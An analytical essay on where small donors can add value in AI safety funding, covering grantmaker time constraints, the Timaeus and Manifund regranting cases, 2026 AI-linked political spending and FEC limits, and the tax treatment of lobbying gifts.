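Suppose a careful investigation takes 30 hours for the small request and 45 for the large one, and a grantmaker's time costs $100 an hour. These figures are assumptions, but the gap in the table would remain under most reasonable changes to them.

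| | $20,000 request | $500,000 request |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the investigation | $3,000 | $4,500 |
| Cost as a share of the grant | 15% | 0.9% |
| Money granted per hour of work | $667 | $11,111 |
| Grants one person can make in 1,500 hours | 50 | 33 |
| Money those grants move | $1M | $16.5M |

Many donors would accept a 15% overhead for a good project. The bigger loss is the large grant that the grantmaker could have investigated in those hours. If the foundation's money would otherwise go unspent, the small grant has to do about 17 times as much good per dollar to justify the time.

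The hurdle is lower if the money would go to some other grant anyway, because then only the improvement counts. Suppose the foundation's last dollar does 6 units of good and the $500,000 grant does 9 per dollar. Investigating the large grant then gains 3 units per dollar, or about 33,000 units per hour of work. The small grant would have to do 56 units per dollar to match that, a little over six times as much as the large one. So a foundation can be right to skip a small grant that is three times as good as its usual ones. A donor who already knows the applicant may need only two hours, and wouldn't have spent them investigating a $500,000 grant.

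Real grantmakers seem to work under even more pressure than this. One who left Coefficient Giving's AI governance team in 2026, after two and a half years, guessed that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. If they direct $1 billion this year, each handles an average of $17 million to $33 million. Over 1,600 working hours, that is at least $10,000 an hour, so a grantmaker could spend no more than two hours on a $20,000 grant without falling below the average. The former grantmaker spent twenty minutes on the guess and had little confidence in it, but even with twice as many people, the limit would be less than four hours.

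The former grantmaker regularly saw Coefficient reject plausibly good enough proposals, or keep them waiting too long, because nobody had time to evaluate them. Coefficient also paused its open call for AI governance proposals, partly so that staff could spend more time seeking out projects and founders. Even in that work, promising ideas kept coming up that nobody explored. The former grantmaker had some reason to stress the shortage, since they were urging readers to take up the job and were about to join another funder. But Coefficient's account agrees with theirs.

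Major funders do sometimes support small projects. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to some students' side project, which became MATS, a training programme that now takes around 100 AI safety researchers at a time. In late 2023 Jaan Tallinn backed more than twenty grants of $20,000 or less, two of them for only $1,000, through Lightspeed Grants, a programme with its own group of evaluators (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). The Long-Term Future Fund, which has since closed, made 327 small grants in one sixteen-month period, averaging about $37,000, according to Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) in *April 2023*.

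### From application to payment

Suppose a researcher has just left a job and needs $20,000 for four months of independent work. A funder has to hear about the project, evaluate it, approve it and pay, and any of these steps can take long enough to use up the researcher's savings.

Coefficient Giving finds most of its grants through its own research, so it may not notice a newcomer. Approval is faster than it used to be, and Coefficient says a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the main investigator. That person may still know much less about the subject than the investigator, and the former grantmaker described having to explain and argue internally for grants that looked obvious to a specialist.

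Funders report their times differently, so the table shows what each figure covers. Lightcone Commons is a new programme that uses the same evaluation method as SFF. AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, pools money from several donors to fill urgent gaps. BlueDot Impact is a training organisation that began making grants in 2026.

| Funder | Stated or reported time | What it covers |
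|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 12 days | First conversation to approval, for a $10M grant to set up a mathematics institute |
| Coefficient Giving | Six weeks | First conversation to confirmation, for Resolution's $160M |
| SFF, main round | Six to eight months | The whole round, with payment afterwards |
| SFF, Speculation Grants | Usually within a month | Approval to payment |
| Lightcone Commons | Two months | Deadline to recommendations, in its first round |
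| Manifund | Days | A quick grant on the platform |
| LTFF | No current figure | Delays were possible even before it closed |
| AISTOF, BlueDot Impact | No clear public figure | Both aim to be fast |

Coefficient's two waiting times come from very large projects that it was eager to support, so they are weak evidence of how long an applicant it doesn't know would wait for a small grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has slow rounds, but its Speculation Grants give applicants some money early. SFF says an applicant now normally needs one of these grants to enter the main round.

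Paying a grant can be difficult even after everyone has agreed to it. SFF can't recommend money for an independent researcher without a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives and manages funds for someone else's project. Manifund had difficulty paying people abroad in 2023 after the transfer company Wise closed its account. It reported that problems with a payment processor delayed a few grants in a later programme by four to five weeks. A friend can send the researcher $3,000 directly, though a US donor gets no tax deduction for a gift to an individual.

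### The Timaeus case

The best-known recent argument for early money concerns Timaeus, a research group that studies how structure forms inside an AI system during training. The group hoped this would lead to better tools for checking what a system has learned. In the summer of 2023 its founder, Jesse Hoogland, asked for money to find out in six months whether the approach could work. He wrote on Manifund that he had no other funding, but he and his colleagues had already sent similar, broader requests to Lightspeed and SFF.

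Manifund had recently started regranting, which means giving chosen individuals a budget to make grants at their own discretion. It publishes each regrant with the regrantor's name and reasons. Rachel Weinberg liked Hoogland's proposal and considered offering a dominant assurance contract, a promise to pay early backers a bonus if a project misses its funding target. Instead she offered to match 10% of what others gave, and the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger accepted. Ryan Kidd and Marcus Abramovitch also contributed, bringing the total to about $143,000.

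| When | Who paid | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Manifund regrantors | $143,000 |
| Late 2023 | Jaan Tallinn, through SFF and Lightspeed | $455,400 |
| 2024 | Donors on Manifund, for a second proposal | $80,680 |
| 2025 | Coefficient Giving, in two grants | About $3.5M |
| July 2026 | Coefficient Giving, to Resolution | $108M, plus up to $52M |

The primary records mostly confirm this history. When it launched in October 2023, Timaeus reported a first grant of $142,000 and sought another $500,000. SFF lists $426,000 from its main process and $29,400 from Lightspeed. For 2025, Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* lists a grant of $1,557,000, which is consistent with the smaller of the two grants Manifund reports.

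In June 2026 Timaeus merged into Resolution, a new organisation that also drew on the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) reported Coefficient's $160 million grant the following month. Coefficient has confirmed the figure, but $52 million of it depends on how hiring goes and how much computing power the group needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*.

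Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) treats Timaeus as if it had been a startup. It credits Timaeus with 20% of the $160 million, or $32 million, and divides that by the $599,700 the group raised in 2023. That gives a return of 53 to 1, which would make the regrantors' $143,000 worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund had spent on regranting since it began.

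The 20% is a cautious guess, since four of the seven founders named by Resolution came from Timaeus. Other parts of the calculation are generous. Without the conditional $52 million, the return drops to 36 and the regrantors' stake falls to about $5.15 million, slightly less than the whole regranting budget. A startup's first investors also end up with a smaller share each time it sells new shares. Manifund assumes that Timaeus "sold" the same fraction of itself every year. If that fraction was 20%, three more years of fundraising would leave the first donors with about half of their original share, which cuts the return from 53 to 27.

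A more basic problem is that the calculation measures money raised, while a donor wants to know how much good the research did. A later funder's enthusiasm is some evidence of quality, but Resolution says that all its research bets could fail.

### What the first $143,000 changed

Hoogland told Manifund that the early support meant the group "could start months earlier than we otherwise would have." This modest claim is probably about right, because SFF and Lightspeed already had applications from the group and within months recommended three times as much as the regrantors had given.

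They might not have done so without the early grant, since their evaluators may have been impressed that Timaeus had already hired people and started work. But the founders had a record before any of this money arrived, including a conference with about 140 online participants. The early grant may also have displaced some of Tallinn's money. SFF set its amounts after Lightspeed's so that applicants to both wouldn't get too much, and it may have taken Manifund's grant into account in the same way.

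The regrant's estimated value depends heavily on these guesses. As a rough calculation, suppose the group's work over the three years before the merger was worth 100 units, and that without the regrant there was an 80% chance of a four-month delay and a 20% chance that the founders would have given up and taken other jobs. Four months is a ninth of three years, so the delay would have reduced that value by about 11 units. The regrant was then worth 0.8 × 11 + 0.2 × 100, or about 29 units. If the founders would certainly have waited, it was worth about 11 units.

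Either figure is far below the 100 units a reader might credit to the people who "launched" Timaeus. But the regrantors supplied only about 3% of the money the group is known to have raised before the merger, so their grant still seems very good.

The second proposal on Manifund had less clear-cut results. In *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, Timaeus asked for $670,000 for four projects, and it received about an eighth of that. Hoogland wrote in his final report on the proposal's page in August 2026 that the group never did one of the projects and never built the detector planned in another. It didn't publish the work it had put first, though some of the ideas went into a later paper with other funding. The last project led to a position paper and further research. Early donors are mostly backing people, who may have good reason to abandon the plan they raised money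 for.

### The grants nobody writes about

To raise money for this year's regranting, Manifund (2026) described six successes and argued that a few are enough to prove the programme's value, because most of the benefit comes from rare hits. This is fair if one hit did enough good to make up for all the failures, and if the early grant caused that hit. But one of the six, Apollo Research, had already raised $2 million from Open Philanthropy and SFF before the regrantors gave it $335,000. Manifund admits that this example is less exciting.

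Manifund doesn't seem to have published a count of the regrants that achieved nothing, but the regrants are public, so someone could compile a success rate. Even if the programme's rate were good, an individual donor could infer little from it about their own prospects. For example, if one early grant in fifty is a hit, a donor who makes ten has an 18% chance of backing at least one hit.

### Who can find them

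In 2023 Joel Becker, a Manifund regrantor, learned that the philosopher Rob Long was about to spend his time applying for jobs and was unsure whether to ask AI companies for a desk and access to their models to study AI consciousness. Becker paid $7,200 for five weeks of Long's research. A year later Long founded Eleos AI, which has since raised more than $2 million and carried out welfare evaluations of an Anthropic model.

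An application process would not easily have found this grant, because Long hadn't applied and Becker already knew about him. But in *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*, Becker wrote that his contacts had mattered less than he expected. Only one of his grants came from private knowledge, and one other from asking for recommendations. He suspected that in-person conversations were what mattered, and he had spent much of that year alone.

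Several of Manifund's other successes, including Timaeus and Neuronpedia, came through its public open call, where anyone could see them. Neuronpedia's first funding was $2,500, and researchers at DeepMind and Anthropic now use its tools. Some of the money also came from people outside the regranting programme. When Joseph Bloom was trying to fund six months of independent research, Dylan Mavrides gave $25,000 of his own money, which brought the project up to its minimum funding. Bloom now leads the model transparency work at the UK's AI Security Institute.

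Manifund argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional's last $100,000. This is plausible for the first few grants, when a donor can pick former colleagues, students or collaborators whose work they have watched for years. It becomes less plausible once the donor runs out of people they know. If a donor values their time at $60 an hour, two hours spent checking a $5,000 gift cost 2.4% of its value. If the applicant is a stranger and a proper check takes 30 hours, the cost is 36%.

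### How quick grants go wrong

Knowing an applicant well also makes it easy to overrate them. Hubinger led the first grant to Timaeus and was one of its two named advisers when it launched two months later. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, gave to the second proposal. He disclosed that he advised Timaeus informally and that its founder worked in FAR.AI's office space, which might earn a little money if Timaeus grew. Manifund accepts such conflicts if people declare them, and said it would probably let Gleave fund a project at FAR.AI itself. A rule against conflicts would exclude many of the best-informed people. But a private donor has nobody to declare a conflict to, so it is worth getting a second opinion from someone who has never met the applicant.

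Fast donors also rely on each other's judgment. Gleave praised the Timaeus team but said he hadn't had time to evaluate its research in depth and asked people not to defer to him on it. Someone who saw only his donation could easily have mistaken it for an expert's endorsement. By contrast, Scott Alexander, who funds projects through his blog, wrote in *ACX Grants Results 2024* (2024) that he passed over several AI safety proposals because he couldn't fully evaluate them. Deception seems to be less common than poor checking. The former Coefficient grantmaker met some grifters, but fewer than expected.

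Better-informed funders may also have turned down a project that is still looking for money. The applicant should be able to say which funders refused and whether they read the proposal properly or ran out of time.

Regrantors can also face the giver's dilemma. Manifund saw some "funding chicken" when several of them liked the same project. Weinberg's offer of a 10% match was one way to break the deadlock.

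### Faster funders in 2026

New programmes are taking over part of this work. BlueDot Impact gives quick grants to individuals and new projects, and planned to expand from $400,000 to about $4 million this year. Lightcone Commons, with initial money from Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and others, expected to give $20 million in 2026 and wants to run four rounds a year. Manifund is seeking $2 million to $5 million for regranting, and hopes employees of AI companies will fund part of their own regranting budgets. Even Resolution has set aside a small part of its grant to fund other people's research.

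A newcomer who applies to several of these is much more likely to get money quickly than Hoogland was in 2023, so a small gift to that person is more likely to displace a grant from another funder. Displacement is less likely when the person needs $800 for a conference next week or would never think of applying.

A donor could offer a loan to someone waiting for a grant decision, which Manifund has also experimented with. If the decision is due in two months, a $5,000 loan for living costs lets the work start now. If the grant comes through and its terms allow it to cover those costs, the donor gets the money back and can use it again.

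## Political gifts with legal limits and lobbying gifts without tax relief

US law bars charities, including foundations, from giving money to candidates for Congress. By contrast, a foundation that overlooks a promising researcher this month could still fund them next month. The billionaire behind a foundation can give to a candidate, but only up to the same limit as any other individual donor. Levin had such limits in mind when he listed political campaigns among the places where small donors can help. *Four Perspectives on Small Donors in EA*, a short essay for people with tens of thousands of dollars a year to give, ranks gifts that large grantmakers can't make above three other strategies.

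### Who may give, and how much

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces the limits for federal races. The table shows what one person could give in the last election cycle, according to the FEC's *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025).

| Recipient | Limit for one person |
|---|---|
| A candidate | $3,500 per election |
| An ordinary PAC | $5,000 a year |
| A party's state and local committees | $10,000 a year in total |
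| A national party committee | $44,300 a year, and more for certain special accounts |
| A super PAC | None |

The primary and the general election count separately, so a donor could give one candidate $7,000, as Inside Political Law's *FEC Raises Contribution Limits for 2025-2026* (2025) explains. Spouses have separate limits even if only one earns money. If a donor gives to a PAC knowing that it will spend much of the gift on the same candidate, the gift counts towards the donor's limit for that candidate, according to the FEC's *Contribution limits to nonconnected PACs*. The candidate limits above expired with the election on November 3, 2026. The FEC adjusts them for inflation in odd-numbered years, so the next ones should be slightly higher.

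US citizens and green card holders may give. Other foreigners may not, and the FEC's *Foreign nationals* (2017) explains that they may not pay for election advertising on their own either. The FEC's *Who can and can't contribute* also lists federal contractors and corporations, including incorporated charities, among those who can't give to candidates. Giving in someone else's name is illegal too, so a donor who has reached the limit can't hand a friend $3,500 to pass on.

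Gifts to federal campaigns are public. A campaign must ask anyone who gives more than $200 for their name, address, occupation and employer, according to the FEC's *Individual contributions to federal candidates and committees* (2020), and the FEC publishes a campaign's reports within 48 hours of receiving them. A donor who may one day want a job under officials of the other party should consider this before giving.

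### What a cap does to displacement

Suppose 300 people each give a House candidate $7,000, for a total of $2.1 million. A billionaire who likes the same candidate can add only another $7,000. Even if he gives nothing because the campaign is already well funded, it loses only that $7,000, so the displacement share is about 0.3%.

But he may also give $2 million to a super PAC, which can buy advertisements for the candidate as long as it doesn't coordinate with the campaign. If the super PAC's managers see that the 300 donors have already paid for plenty of advertising, they may spend the $2 million on another race, in which case the cap hasn't prevented displacement.

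Displacement does less damage than usual here, though, because the money the campaign gains is more useful than the super PAC money it loses. Suppose a dollar does 10 units of good in the campaign's own account, 5 if a super PAC spends it on the same race, and 4 if the super PAC spends it on its next choice of race. If the super PAC withdraws a dollar for every dollar given to the campaign, each donated dollar gains the race 10 units, loses it 5, and gains the other race 4, for a net gain of 9. If the two kinds of money were interchangeable, full displacement would reduce the net gain to 4.

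### Why campaigns prefer direct gifts

Political professionals call direct gifts to campaigns "hard money". Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* gives several reasons why hard money may be worth more per dollar than gifts to super PACs. A campaign can spend it on staff, rallies, or whichever message the candidate thinks works best. A super PAC has to guess what the campaign needs, and it spends part of its money on high salaries for its own employees. Brendan Steinhauser, a strategist who has worked for both campaigns and super PACs, said candidates want their campaigns fully funded before they want help from a super PAC.

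Candidates also get cheaper advertising. Federal law makes broadcasters charge them the lowest rate for comparable airtime in the 45 days before a primary and the 60 days before a general election. Super PACs have no such right. If a super PAC pays twice as much for a slot, $7,000 from the campaign buys as much airtime as $14,000 from the super PAC. The rule doesn't cover mail or online advertising, so the advantage shrinks as campaigns move away from television.

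Many employees of AI companies have acted on this reasoning. By the end of March 2026, Anthropic staff had made 302 political donations totalling more than $880,000. Their median gift was $3,500, the limit for one election. The largest totals went to Alex Bores, a New York legislator ($186,000), and Scott Wiener, a California state senator (more than $110,000). Each had written a prominent state law on AI safety.

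Transformer, whose main donor is Coefficient Giving, thought gifts on this scale could help decide races. That is possible in a low-spending race. But only 27 people giving the maximum could supply what Bores had received from Anthropic staff, and one outside group later spent about 80 times that amount to support him. His campaign could presumably use each dollar better than the outside group could, but it is very unlikely that the difference was large enough to make up for the gap in spending.

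### AI money in the 2026 elections

Most of the AI-related money came through two networks, each of which supported candidates from both parties. One, Leading the Future, launched with $100 million (Fortune, 2025) and wants light national rules in place of differing state laws. Its largest donors include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. It has one super PAC for Democrats and another for Republicans.

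Public First Action wants stronger oversight of AI and more transparency from AI companies. It is a 501(c)(4) with ties to super PACs for each party, and is led by former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026). The group had raised $80 million by the end of June. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* attributes half of that to Anthropic, but the gift Anthropic announced was $20 million. An article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website reports that this gift may be spent only on educating the public about AI policy.

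So a small donor who gives to the side that wants more regulation is often giving alongside an AI company and its staff. Sludge's *AI Super PACs Are Unleashing Millions to Tilt Primaries in Their Favor* (2026) describes the contest as a civil war inside the industry. Outside donors might still give the pro-regulation side some independence, as they might an evaluator, but it would take a great many of them to matter compared with $80 million.

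Public First spent more than $63 million on the midterms and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The table covers some of the best-documented races and adds figures from Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (2026) and UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

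| Candidate | Race | AI-related spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores (D) | New York House primary | $15M for him from Public First, $8M against from Leading the Future | Lost |
| Scott Wiener (D) | California House seat | $3M from Public First to a committee supporting him | Won |
| Valerie Foushee (D) | North Carolina House primary | More than $1.6M for her from Public First | Won |
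| Jared Moskowitz (D) | Florida House seat | More than $300,000 for him from Leading the Future, in the primary | Won |
| Byron Donalds (R) | Florida governor | More than $2M for him from Leading the Future | Won |
| Darline Graham (R) | South Carolina Senate seat | $4.8M in support from groups in or close to Leading the Future | Lost |

Bores had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, and Leading the Future made him its first major target. His side outspent it by almost two to one, but he still lost the June primary. The contest also hurt Leading the Future's funding. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned gift of $25 million, and in October the investor Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic funder, said he wouldn't give again. Bores's supporters can't claim all the credit for this, because much of the anger was about the $8 million spent against him.

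Wiener led the effort to pass SB 53, a California law on transparency in AI development, and won his seat. Manny Rutinel, a Democrat who worked on Colorado's AI law and also had Public First's support, won his too. Public First also backed Republicans, including Celeste Maloy of Utah, who has introduced legislation on evaluating AI systems for nuclear-related risks. Several of the other Republicans it supported lost their races.

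Ten of Public First's 17 congressional candidates won, as did 41 of Leading the Future's 48, with two of the latter's races still too close to call when NDTV Profit counted. These totals are weak evidence of what the money achieved. Leading the Future backed many people in safe seats, and most of its candidates in close races lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. It was also a strong year for Democrats, which helped Public First's Democrats and hurt both groups' Republicans.

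A winning candidate may also disappoint the people who paid for the advertisements. Donalds endorsed state AI rules that Leading the Future's funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's biggest beneficiaries, called for federal "guardrails" that would make AI development careful and transparent. A donor to a pro-regulation candidate runs the same risk, though it is smaller with a candidate like Wiener, who has already written a law.

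### How much money changes votes

Candidates who spend more tend to win, but donors also like to back candidates who would win anyway. To separate the two effects, Steven Levitt (1994) studied House races in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once. He found that changes in their spending between races had only a very small effect on their vote.

Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 49 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising. Their best estimate of the average effect on candidate choice in general elections was zero. Most voters had already settled on a party. Persuasion seems to work better in primaries, where all the candidates belong to one party and voters may know little about any of them.

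The AI networks put $50.7 million into primaries and then largely stopped, with only 5% of their direct spending going to contested general elections, according to an analysis by The Intercept summarised in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). Leading the Future said it could do more in primaries to make candidates known and shape their views on AI. The Intercept said the networks pulled back once they saw how much voters disliked data centres.

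As a rough calculation, suppose an extra $250,000 shifts the margin of a House primary by one percentage point, and every margin from a ten-point loss to a ten-point win is equally likely. A $7,000 gift then shifts the margin by 0.028 points and has about a 1 in 700 chance of changing the winner. At that rate, donors pay about $5 million for each extra victory, or $10 million if money has half as much effect.

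The first dollars spent on a race must have much more effect than the last. If every $250,000 moved the result by one point, Public First's $15 million would have shifted the New York primary by 60 points, which is absurd. A $7,000 gift therefore helps most when it goes to a candidate who has a real chance of winning but is still little known. Once a race is famous for its AI money, another $7,000 probably has very little effect.

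### The Flynn campaign

The essay on small donors uses a $5,800 gift to pandemic prevention as its example of money that large grantmakers can't replace. In 2022, one person could give a candidate at most $5,800 across the primary and general elections. That year, many people in effective altruism gave to Carrick Flynn, a researcher who had never held office and was running in a Democratic primary for a new House seat in Oregon. He wanted Congress to do far more to prevent pandemics.

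A super PAC funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, then spent more than $10 million supporting Flynn. He finished second, with about half as many votes as the winner, state legislator Andrea Salinas. The super PAC made him much better known, but many voters also learned that a cryptocurrency billionaire was trying to get a newcomer elected. One writer on political giving later thought Bankman-Fried's support had almost certainly reduced Flynn's chances.

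Nobody can know how the primary would have gone without the $10 million, and an unknown candidate might have lost by more. But the race is a warning to small donors, because neither the candidate nor the people who gave $5,800 had any say over what the super PAC did. Bores had a similar problem in 2026, when his opponents used Public First's support to accuse him of being beholden to billionaires.

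### The case for lobbying groups

Donors can also influence laws, rather than elections, by giving to a 501(c)(4) group that lobbies. Such a group may campaign too, as long as campaigning isn't its main activity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (2025). Federal law doesn't cap gifts to these groups, so there is no legal limit to keep major funders from displacing small donors.

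The 2026 post *Stop donating to AI safety research*, also circulated as *if you want us to win; choose advocacy instead*, argues that large funders have trouble giving to advocacy groups. Private foundations may support only the groups' nonpartisan work and must monitor how the money is spent. Most donor-advised funds and company matching schemes don't give to these groups. Coefficient Giving can, but worries about its reputation when a group takes on particular companies. Individual donors don't face these restrictions or reputational concerns.

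According to the post, eleven big technology companies spent more than $105 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a 501(c)(4), spent $310,000. Meanwhile, several research and training charities each got more than $25 million from Coefficient.

The $105 million exaggerates the gap, because it presumably includes lobbying on taxes, antitrust and other issues. The $310,000 is also only one group's spending, and other groups lobby for AI safety. A fairer comparison is with OpenAI alone, which spent $2.99 million, about ten times as much as the Action Fund.

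The post had counted only three policy grants among the 158 that Coefficient's AI fund listed for 2025, but one commenter named five more recipients from the grants above $1 million alone, including the Center for a New American Security and GovAI. The author accepted the correction but thought all five were 501(c)(3)s. Coefficient had also given $3 million to Americans for Responsible Innovation, a 501(c)(4), in 2024.

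Another commenter thought the distinction between research and advocacy mattered more than tax status. Several 501(c)(3)s do advocacy, including some that campaign for a pause in AI development, and most of them are short of money too. If large funders avoid advocacy in general, a donor can infer little about *f* from a group's tax status. The author agreed in part but still expected the shortage to be worst among 501(c)(4)s. The closure of the Center for AI Policy gives some support to both views. *And the need for more AIS advocacy work* attributes the closure partly to hiring mistakes and partly to funders who favoured research over advocacy.

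Public First Action is also a 501(c)(4), and it raised $80 million in less than a year, so small donors who want to fill a gap should probably look elsewhere. The Secure AI Project especially wanted individual donors, at any amount, as evidence of a broader base of support, according to *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors?*, a discussion Eevee (2025) started on the Effective Altruism Forum. ControlAI, which has briefed more than 250 lawmakers in four countries, accepts only gifts of $100,000 or more.

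Unlike a gift to a candidate, a gift to a 501(c)(4) can usually stay private. Some donors will welcome that, but it is a drawback for groups that demand openness from AI companies. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticises Public First Action for passing at least $5.5 million to super PACs without naming the original donors. Leading the Future also has a nonprofit arm that needn't disclose its donors.

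### What the lost deduction costs

Gifts to 501(c)(4)s generally aren't deductible as charitable contributions, according to the IRS's *Donations to Section 501(c)(4) organizations*. Gifts to campaigns aren't either. If a donor gives up a deduction to fund a lobbying group, the group has to do more good per dollar than a charity would to make up for it. How much more depends on the donor's taxes.

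In the post's example, a donor earns $5 million and gives $1 million to a 501(c)(3). Since the start of 2026, donors who itemize can't deduct the portion of their yearly giving below 0.5% of their income, which is $25,000 here. Deducting the other $975,000 saves $341,250 in tax at 35%, the maximum rate a new rule allows top earners, so the gift costs the donor $658,750 after tax. For the same cost, the donor could give $658,750 to a lobbying group, which would have to do about 1.52 times as much good per dollar to match the deductible gift.

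Few small donors are in that position. The next table uses the same method for smaller gifts and ignores state taxes. The two donors who earn $150,000 are single and have a marginal tax rate of 24%.

| Donor | Deductible gift | Real cost | How much better a lobbying dollar must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earns $5M, itemizes | $1M | $658,750 | 1.52 times |
| Earns $3M, itemizes, no other charitable gifts | $15,000 | $15,000 | Equal |
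| Earns $3M, itemizes, already gives $15,000 elsewhere | $15,000 | $9,750 | 1.54 times |
| Earns $150,000, itemizes | $5,000 | $3,980 | 1.26 times |
| Earns $150,000, doesn't itemize | $5,000 | $4,760 | 1.05 times |

In the post's second case, an Anthropic engineer's $15,000 gift gets no tax advantage because all of it falls below the 0.5% floor. If the engineer already gives $15,000 to other charities, those gifts use up the floor and the new gift gets the advantage.

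The last row probably describes most small donors. According to Nonprofit Law Blog's *501(c)(4) Social Welfare Organizations*, fewer than 14% of taxpayers itemize after the 2017 tax changes. Those who didn't itemize got no deduction from 2022 to 2025. From 2026, a single non-itemizer can deduct $1,000 of gifts and a couple $2,000, according to CASE, an association for school and university fundraisers. In the table, this deduction saves the donor $240 on a $5,000 gift.

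Displacement can matter more than the deduction. In the earlier invented example, a dollar to a research group did 7.4 units of good if a foundation cut its own funding for the group by 50 cents in response, and 4.8 if it cut the full dollar. For the donor who doesn't itemize, a lobbying group with no displacement would have to do 7.8 units of good per dollar to match the half-displaced gift and 5.0 to match the fully displaced one. For the millionaire in the first row, it would have to do 11.2 and 7.3.

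Employees whose shares have risen in value can avoid capital gains tax by giving the shares to a 501(c)(4) instead of selling them, according to a correction to Transformer's article on hard money. Giving shares to a campaign doesn't avoid the tax.

### The claim that political gifts do five times as much

In October 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, who advises donors on AI policy, answered Eevee's question about lobbying groups by recommending two of them. He added that some opportunities to give to politicians and PACs "seem 5x as impactful as the best c4s," and invited people with at least $20,000 to give to contact him. He didn't publish the reasoning behind this estimate. The 2026 post on lobbying repeated the figure, but its author hadn't checked it or spoken to him.

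He may have good private reasons for his estimate. But he was describing opportunities he had chosen himself, so it doesn't apply to political gifts in general. Neither kind of gift is deductible, so tax doesn't affect the comparison unless the donor is giving shares.

If donors in the invented House primary pay $5 million for each extra victory, the claim that their money does five times as much good as it would at the best lobbying groups requires one victory to be worth as much as $25 million given to those groups. That is about 80 times what the Center for AI Safety Action Fund spent on lobbying in 2025. A victory could conceivably be worth that much if the candidate would lead on the issue in Congress for twenty years, but this is hard to believe of someone who would merely vote the right way.

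Even a very committed member of Congress would need many other votes to pass a law. As Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election, AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Blocking a law takes fewer votes. Much of the fight in 2026 was over whether Congress should override state AI laws, so a few more members who want to keep those laws could have a disproportionate effect.

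Early gifts could also cost much less than $5 million per victory. Stein-Perlman wrote eight months before the New York primary, when $7,000 could still help an AI safety candidate hire staff and look serious to other donors. By June 2026, someone giving to Bores was adding to a race that already had more than $20 million of AI money in it. The estimate is now a year old, and the elections it was presumably about are over. Donors in the next cycle could ask Stein-Perlman how much he thinks their gift would change a particular candidate's chances, and how much lobbying he would give up for that victory.

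## Work that large funders choose not to support

Foundations can't legally give to candidates for Congress, but they stay out of some other areas by choice. Good Ventures has no grants in the areas it has chosen not to fund, so it can't respond to a gift there by cutting its own giving. The gift's displacement share is therefore close to 0, and each dollar given is worth about *v*, the good that one more dollar does in that area.

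But *v* can be low, or even negative, and displacement limits the damage from a donor's bad choices as well as the benefit from good ones. Suppose a donor misjudges a project, and each extra dollar it gets does 10 units of harm. If a foundation already funds the project and cuts its grant by the full amount of the gift, the project gets no bigger, and each freed dollar does 4.8 units of good elsewhere, as in the invented example. In an area that every foundation avoids, each dollar of the same gift does 10 units of harm.

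### What Good Ventures stopped funding

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it was leaving several smaller areas. They made up less than 5% of its yearly giving and less than 10% of any one field it supported. It also had no plans to enter new causes in the near term. It told the affected groups, but the announcement didn't name the areas. Todd (2025), in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI*, made his own list of the work that had lost support:

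- many right-leaning think tanks, such as the Foundation for American Innovation;
- "post-alignment" causes, which would still matter if AI systems reliably did what people wanted, such as whether the systems can suffer and how to regulate explosive economic growth;
- the rationality community, a movement for better reasoning that took up AI risk early, including the website LessWrong, its parent organisation Lightcone, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI);
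- outreach to high-school students.

Todd also listed groups that Good Ventures didn't fund, or didn't fully fund, for other reasons. He thought there were probably more than twenty think tanks outside the US that didn't want to seem influenced by an American organisation. These think tanks turn down the money themselves, so a donor who lives in the same country can offer support that Good Ventures can't.

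The cuts were small for Good Ventures but large for the groups that lost the money. Todd estimated that Good Ventures supplied more than half of all philanthropic funding for AI safety, and that groups in the excluded categories had access to only about a quarter of the available money. He had just helped recommend grants for SFF, and guessed that these groups had to be 1.5 to 3 times as good as others to win one. On that guess, if Good Ventures' last dollar does 6 units of good, the last dollar given to an excluded group would do 9 to 18, roughly two to four times the value of a fully displaced gift.

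This is one person's estimate from a single grant round in 2024. SFF gave more than $19 million, above its target of $5–15 million, and still left funding gaps. It published a list of the groups that would have received more if it had given another $5 million or $10 million. The list is a much better starting point than guessing which groups a funder has missed, though Todd warned that the evaluators had put less effort into that part of the ranking.

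### The reasons Moskovitz gave

Good Ventures attributed the decision to a shortage of attention. It had added new areas quickly, and the time each one required had stretched its leaders too thin. They wanted to concentrate on work in which they felt "more bought in". Good Ventures said that it, and not Open Philanthropy's staff, had made the decision, and that the decision didn't reflect the value of the grantees' work. It also admitted that it was very likely leaving significant opportunities behind.

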